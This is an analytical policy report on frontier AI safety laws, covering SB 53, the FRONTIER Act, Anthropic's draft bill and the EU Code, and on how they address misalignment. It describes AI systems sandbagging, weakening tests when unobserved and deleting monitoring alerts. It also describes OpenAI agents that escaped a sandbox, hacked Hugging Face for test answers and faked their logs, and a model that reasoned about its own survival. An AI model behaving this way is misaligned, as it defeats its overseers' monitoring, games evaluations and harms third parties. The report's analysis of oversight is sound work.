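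Unlike the state laws, the bill also weighs risks in proportion to their size. Licensed outside evaluators would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed what remained, considering both probability and magnitude. Even a small chance of extinction would therefore count heavily, although a company could argue that its model would cure enough diseases to justify the risk.

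The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as present or impending. The power over development and internal use matters because a misaligned model might escape its developer before release. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan adds that the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

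These orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat its action against Fable 5 on those grounds, the administration would have to make the required findings and give the company a hearing.

The bill gives licensed evaluators, but not developers, an immunity that resembles SB 3444's shield. If a catastrophic risk from a model they had assessed turned into harm, people could sue them only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. An evaluator who negligently missed a flaw might have to pay if an accident injured 40 people but not if it injured 51. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single mistake could bankrupt them. The bill replaces the threat of lawsuits with the threat of losing a licence.

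The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside verification and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the Act targets. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that more protective state laws would stand under a summary Trahan published on 19 November. The federal duties would then be a minimum, and a state could bring back a release ban.

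### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the risk of a disaster above the states' harm threshold was both foreseeable and imminent. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

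Even if that threshold were met, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could have suspended one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

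Suppose an AI company discovers that a model has been behaving deceptively in safety tests, but nobody knows what it would do if released. SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could impose a 45-day pause after a preliminary determination that the danger was imminent. Anthropic's draft would have required the government to persuade a judge first. Imminence is a difficult standard to meet for misalignment, because a model that conceals its aims may not look imminently dangerous until it acts.

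The case for involving a court is that officials can abuse a power to block models, perhaps to punish a company they dislike. Hashim, who is highly critical of the draft, attributes its caution to how the executive branch has treated Anthropic. But the FRONTIER Act also lets developers challenge orders in court, and its orders expire, so it can limit abuse without making the government wait for a judge during an emergency.

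Hashim found some parts of Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. He objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have overridden the three state frontier laws. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

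An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

None of these federal proposals was law in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had replaced the June draft, and Anthropic's text remained a company's proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire and need to be reintroduced. By then, New York's law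 and the first parts of Illinois's will have taken effect.

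## Safety plans, public reports and outside checks on misalignment

SB 53 does not ban any models, so its value against misalignment depends on what its requirements reveal. In a hypothetical case, a company uses an unreleased model to write much of the code for its next one. The model has learned to weaken the automated tests that should catch its mistakes, but does so only when it predicts that nobody will check. The company has not noticed, and nobody has been harmed.

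### What a frontier AI framework must describe

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters. The text in AGORA lists them in this order:

1. following national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
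5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that circumvents oversight.

The tenth topic describes the invented case almost exactly. The fourth matters too, because a company's staff are usually the first to use a new model.

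The verb "approaches" gives companies a lot of discretion, however. A developer could cover the fifth topic by writing that it rarely uses outsiders. It could cover the tenth by promising to read a small sample of the model's work each month, but that sample might never include the weakened tests. New York asks for more detail on internal use.

The second topic also steers companies towards testing a model's abilities rather than its tendencies. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must examine both. A developer can reasonably defend testing only abilities by arguing that a model too weak to cause a disaster is safe whatever its aims, but this argument stops applying as models become more capable.

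Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a company that had promised to read samples of its model's work would have to explain why if it stopped.

The framework that binds a company under SB 53 need not be its best-known safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's separate compliance framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could depart from its advertised policy on internal deployment, and the attorney general could probably sue only if the company had misled people about it.

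### The report at release

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It may include these summaries in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes findings on misalignment from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found that the model rarely acted deceptively but sometimes gave deliberately poor answers to questions on subjects such as biology. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. When Apollo instructed the model to sabotage another model's training, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's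 inability to do harm.

The statute requires only summaries, so much less would have satisfied it. It also requires no release report for a model that stays inside the company, such as the one that weakens tests, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2 that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The public learned this from one of the risk reports that Anthropic issues every three to six months, not from a release report.

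METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, thinks regular reports suit misalignment better. Its June 2026 progress report called periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" than assessing one model at its public release (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot of this approach, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies joined voluntarily and could drop out without public notice, so the company with the most to hide might not take part in a future pilot.

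California lets a developer publish its release report on the day of release, while signatories of the EU Code must report to the AI Office beforehand.

### Confidential summaries on internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This duty is the most likely to cover the model that weakens tests, but the summary reflects only what the company believes, so a company that thinks its tests are sound will report a low risk.

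The office does not automatically receive the underlying evidence, such as records of what the model did. The summary is exempt from California's Public Records Act, and only staff with a specific need to know may read it. The law expressly lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature or the federal government, but that permission does not mention internal-use summaries. The office's annual report will cover only incidents.

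Secrecy will probably make a company write more candidly, because rivals and hackers cannot read the result. But it also leaves only a handful of state employees to recognise a warning that the company itself may have missed.

### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

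A company would break this rule if it had seen the weakened tests and still told the public that its models respected oversight. It probably would not break the rule if it did not know about them, although the state could argue that its confidence was unreasonable if it had never checked.

If AI progress reaches twice the pace it had before AI began speeding up research, Anthropic treats that as a possible warning of AI systems that improve themselves. In the public version of its August report, the company said progress had accelerated, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that it had already passed that figure. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have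 told readers more than the public wording did.

Anthropic's wording was defensible because its central estimate was below two, it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, and it told the public that it had become less confident. But readers could not see how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

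Developers may also redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore obtain the removed passages later, but the public cannot check them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that publishing it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. SB 53's redaction rule does not cover reports that outside groups publish voluntarily, but a developer making redactions under the law could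 give much the same reason by calling the information a trade secret.

### Employees who notice a problem

Employees may discover problems that published documents omit. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

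These protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who found the weakened tests would qualify. A programmer who came across them while fixing something else might not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. Contractors have even less protection, because the special rules cover only employees.

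From January 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about what covered employees have reported. These reports could reveal a pattern across the industry even if no company admitted to a problem.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

SB 53 lets developers set their own standards, so Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summarised it as requiring them to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it.

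The main reply is that a published promise becomes enforceable. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. Publication also lets customers and journalists compare companies, which may shame the least careful into improving.

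But making promises enforceable can discourage companies from making precise ones. A vague promise such as "we monitor internal use as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike "we will read 5% of the model's internal work every week." In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin also complains that Anthropic abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends that change, too, as flexibility.

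### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The release led to the first public dispute about whether a company had kept its promises under SB 53. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

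OpenAI's Preparedness Framework linked the High rating to safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

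OpenAI answered that it had intended to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High-rated model needed the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI's reading makes technical sense, because a model that can break into computers but soon loses track of its plan is unlikely to escape and stay free. That does not establish that the framework contained the condition, and Calvin wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

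Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxy tests and expert opinion. Some of its evidence suggested that the model did have such autonomy. The card's cybersecurity section reports "improved long-horizon autonomy", and testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the security firm Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which required planning and recovery from errors.

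OpenAI assumed that the model might have High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it did not make the same assumption about long-range autonomy, which it also lacked a reliable way to rule out.

One exercise is especially relevant to oversight because it showed that the model could erase evidence of its own actions. During a simulated attack on a network, the model set off so many alerts that the exercise stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, entered the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had asked it to attack the network, so the exercise did not prove that the model had misaligned aims.

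OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, and it believed the results suggested that this model had a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring system reviewed the model's work only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this was not an adequate safeguard against harm during internal use.

If the Preparedness Framework was legally binding, as the Midas Project maintained, OpenAI could defend itself in two ways. It could argue that the system card only explained the framework, but a court would have to accept that the old wording allowed this reading. Or it could argue that the card changed the framework. OpenAI would then have published the change within the permitted 30 days, but it would still have to explain why the old wording did not apply when staff began using the model. The good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, but not the separate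 duty to follow the framework.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the public may never learn whether the state examined the allegation unless the case goes to court.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes far more than SB 53 requires, so its documents are a good test of how much detailed disclosure can establish. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page August document that disclosed Model 2, bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment hidden across all situations is very unlikely. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company could avert a catastrophe if such hidden misalignment did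 exist. The case therefore depends more on the models being weak or well-behaved than on Anthropic's ability to contain a capable, misaligned model.

Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might be better at covert action than it believes, or might recognise tests more often than it believes and behave well because they know they are being tested. SiliconANGLE reports that the company raised its estimate of this kind of risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

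The company also disclosed several lapses of its own. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and another in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The company had also repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which can teach a model to write what scores well and hide its real reasons. Such disclosures are useful to outside researchers, but SB 53's requirement for summaries does not clearly cover them.

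METR staff then assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

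The reviewers' agreement is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but it can't be extended to stronger ones. Their doubts about monitoring may matter more in the long run, because monitoring is the safeguard most likely to catch a model that weakens tests. A state official who read only the public version would have rated monitoring too highly. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, however, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

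METR (2026) had expressed similar doubts in March, after reviewing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and it noted mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

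At the time, neither organisation knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside company's real system in January. This happened during a cybersecurity test, before the model's public release, so METR's statement about public use was accurate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for such cases, across about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant files. Staff found them in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found no further cases as serious.

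### Trust but verify

California's own experts had recommended that companies disclose information and that independent parties check it, an approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They drew partly on the example of the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) quotes their warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient" and argues that, without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases.

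Bommasani and colleagues named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments. The legislature borrowed many of their phrases for SB 53's findings, including this one, but left out third-party evaluations. The earlier SB 1047 would have made outside audits mandatory, as Lawfare notes.

Illinois's yearly audits will restore part of this from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, limited access to its models as it described, and reported the results honestly. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have to decide what the framework required, which would give the state a second opinion. But the auditor has to work largely from the company's plan. If that plan relies on tests that a model can recognise and pass, a company with a misaligned model could still pass the audit.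 Yearly audits are also infrequent, since a company may introduce several new models between them.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are planning to audit AI companies before anyone knows what to measure. Researchers have no settled method for finding out whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies seldom make standardised claims that outsiders could check, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on that test. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, since researchers cannot build standards on judgments they cannot inspect.

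Some companies have given evaluators access without waiting for a legal requirement. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The six team members received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic did have a veto over METR's October review but did not use it. For the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced.

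OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejects that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published the terms, and METR's blunt criticism of the August report is some evidence of independence. The point about authority still holds, because a bank cannot dismiss a government examiner whose findings it dislikes.

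Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a critical first step that California must build on. Their November 2026 report examines how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort through incident information. They want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research and then improve very quickly.

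The state will have to recruit its experts from the same small field as the companies it oversees. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, the SB 1047 critic who served on the report's advisory group, now works at OpenAI.

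## Incident reporting and the 2026 OpenAI agent intrusion

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so it can alert the state even when a company's safety plan or risk summary was wrong about what its models would do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The intrusion was the first major test of California's reporting rule, and state officials concluded that the rule did not apply.

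### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The text of SB 53 in AGORA recognises four kinds of incident that every frontier developer must report:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
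- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer must therefore report stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. One injury is enough, and the statute sets no minimum severity, so a broken wrist would qualify. A catastrophic risk that materialises without injuring anyone counts only if it causes more than $1 billion in property loss. Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before any harm has occurred.

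The deception rule is the most useful of the four for detecting misalignment, but it applies only when a model deceives its own developer. It would not cover a model that hid its actions only from a customer, or from the owner of a computer it had broken into. The model must also use the deception to subvert controls or monitoring, so a false claim to have finished a task might not count.

Because of the exception for tests, companies don't have to report deliberate experiments, such as the one in which a Claude model indicated an intent to blackmail an engineer. Without the exception, a company that looked hard for deception would have to file more reports than one that never looked. But the exception covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", so it would not apply if a model secretly disabled the software recording a test of its chemistry knowledge.

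The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to interpret because the statute gives no baseline. A company that switched the model off immediately could argue that the risk had fallen. Given the word "demonstrates", a more natural reading is that the deception must reveal a greater danger than people had reason to suspect. Even then, the danger must be large enough to meet the legal definition of catastrophic risk, so a weak model could repeatedly deceive its developer without causing a reportable incident.

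### How actual harm became a condition

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 list of changes. The committee did not specify which kinds, but they are most likely stolen weights and loss of control, since both now count only if they cause death or injury.

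SB 1047 would have covered events that only raised the risk of harm. It defined an AI safety incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways: a model acting by itself in a way no user had requested, the escape or theft of its weights, a critical failure of its developer's technical or administrative controls, or unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. The original RAISE Act had a very similar list, but New York dropped it when it adopted California's wording.

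If a thief copied the weights of a model that can help people make nerve agents, SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, when police might still have had a chance of recovering the copy. SB 53 requires a report only after somebody has been hurt. Its 24-hour emergency rule would not require an earlier report, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

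### Deadlines and recipients

New York and Illinois use the same four kinds of incident as California but allow much less time.

| Jurisdiction | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | First official summary due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2027 |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2028 |
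| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 1 January 2029 |
| EU, for signatories of the Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No date set |

Section 15(c) of the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly sets the state's deadline at 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same figure, though some other accounts give 15 days. All three states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

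The state laws differ in when the reporting deadline starts as well as in how long it is. California's deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so a company could spend weeks deciding whether an event qualified and then argue that it had only just discovered one. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the deadline runs from when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

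A company could one day satisfy these rules by reporting to the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may accept a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, even if companies following that standard send nothing to California. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, according to DWT. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits.

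The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, which start when a company learns that its model was involved. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.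 It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

### What the agents did

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the intrusion on 21 July. The company had been testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse dangerous requests and switched off the filters it uses in public products.

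The models were not supposed to have direct internet access in the test environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in other software, used it to get out, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the answers from a database. They also used login details found online to enter four accounts on other services.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, quotes Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

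OpenAI concluded that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. This is a clear case of misalignment, because the company wanted to measure the models' hacking skill and the models stole the answers instead. They took a shortcut, like the boat that collected points without finishing its race, but theirs involved breaking into another company's computers. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were trying to harm anyone or to stay free after the test.

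An OpenAI representative told the August hearing that three rare conditions had combined: the agents' improvised way of passing messages, an unusually persistent model, and a hacking test with reduced safeguards. The company had found no evidence that the agents took its customers' data or gained broad access to Hugging Face's, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). OpenAI stopped the tests, shut down the prototype and redesigned its test environment.

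### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI said in a statement that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Fifteen state attorneys general later wrote that the company had not known its agents were loose until Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. In both accounts, Hugging Face acted independently. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun to contain the damage when the companies made contact.

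The disagreement matters because every reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. If OpenAI had not noticed the attack, even a one-hour deadline would not have produced a report while it was under way. California's 15 days would have been long enough either way, because OpenAI made its public statement 12 days after the hacking actions began.

There were warnings before the intrusion. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The attorneys general cited press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that OpenAI had seen similar misaligned behaviour in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. Reporting those warnings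 would have been more useful than reporting the intrusion, because officials could have asked about OpenAI's test environment before July.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

### Why officials said SB 53 did not apply

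Snow told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, but did not go through the statute's four kinds of incident. Three are easy to rule out. Nobody had died or suffered a reported injury, which excludes the kinds involving stolen weights and loss of control, and no one has suggested the damage came near $1 billion.

The deception rule is much harder to dismiss. Hiding messages and faking activity logs look like deceptive techniques, and OpenAI was relying on its monitoring to see what its agents were doing. The exception for tests probably does not help the company, because it designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The exception is narrower than Mission Local implies when it describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

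The agents' behaviour arguably also demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk. They evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, two kinds of conduct in the legal definition. A model able to attack Hugging Face in this way might also attack a hospital network or a power company.

OpenAI could plausibly reply that the agents faked their logs to do well on the test and did not aim to subvert its monitoring, so the rule would not cover their behaviour. The published facts do not settle what the agents were aiming to do. OpenAI could also say that an internal prototype, tested without normal safeguards and then shut down, did not materially increase the risk of a disaster. This argument is less convincing because the public GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and OpenAI itself called the incident unprecedented. At the hearing, OpenAI's representative declined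 to classify the event legally until the company had finished investigating.

Officials may not have known all of this on 10 August, since METR and Redwood published their findings later that month. But Cal OES did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true of the law in general, but it does not explain why the deception rule failed to cover this incident.

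The legislature's background paper may have added to the confusion. It said the law requires reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but it left out deception. A loss of control is reportable only if it has already injured someone, and one injury is enough. At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, suggested instead that a loss of control must foreseeably threaten 50 people or $1 billion.

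### The same event under other laws

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, and he is probably right. The agents' escape from a closed environment was a critical failure of technical controls, and no user had asked them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could have disputed whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, but that would have been hard to argue after the agents broke into a real company. The warnings in May might also have qualified, depending on what OpenAI saw.

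A report would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode considers SB 1047's mandatory audits and its duty to take precautions more important than reporting. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have advanced California's AI policy by about two years.

New York and Illinois would face the same dispute over deception as California, because they copied its definition. Once their laws take effect, a company in OpenAI's position will have three days to report if the rule applies. The original RAISE Act would probably have covered the intrusion for the same reasons as SB 1047.

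In Europe, the clearest basis for requiring a report is the Code's rule that companies report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI has signed the Code, and one of the models was on sale to the public, but OpenAI could argue that the versions it tested were internal research models outside the Act. The Act's own definition of a serious incident is harder to meet, because stolen test answers may not amount to serious harm to property. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders would not normally know whether OpenAI filed one.

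| Event | California, New York and Illinois | SB 1047 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to elicit deception | No report | Only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | No incident report, though the result may belong in the company's model report |
| A thief copies model weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report if the theft raised the risk of critical harm | Report within 5 days |
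| A loss of control kills one person | Report | Report if the event raised the risk of critical harm | Report within 10 days |
| The Hugging Face intrusion | Officials in California say no, but the deception rule may apply | Probably report | Probably report within 5 days |

The third case shows that SB 1047 was not broader in every respect. SB 53 requires a report of any death from loss of control, but SB 1047 might not have required one for a fatal accident that revealed no wider danger, because one death was far below its definition of critical harm.

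### Investigations under general law

In a letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, from states including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. None of the 15 states has a law like SB 53, but the attorneys general could still act without one. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the intrusion and of any earlier intrusions, and that it protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

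They also told OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that its testing was safe. A lasting ban would have a serious drawback, because companies use such tests to learn whether a model has become dangerously capable. OpenAI's representative argued for "safer testing and stronger defense, not less testing". A temporary halt is easier to defend, and OpenAI had already imposed one.

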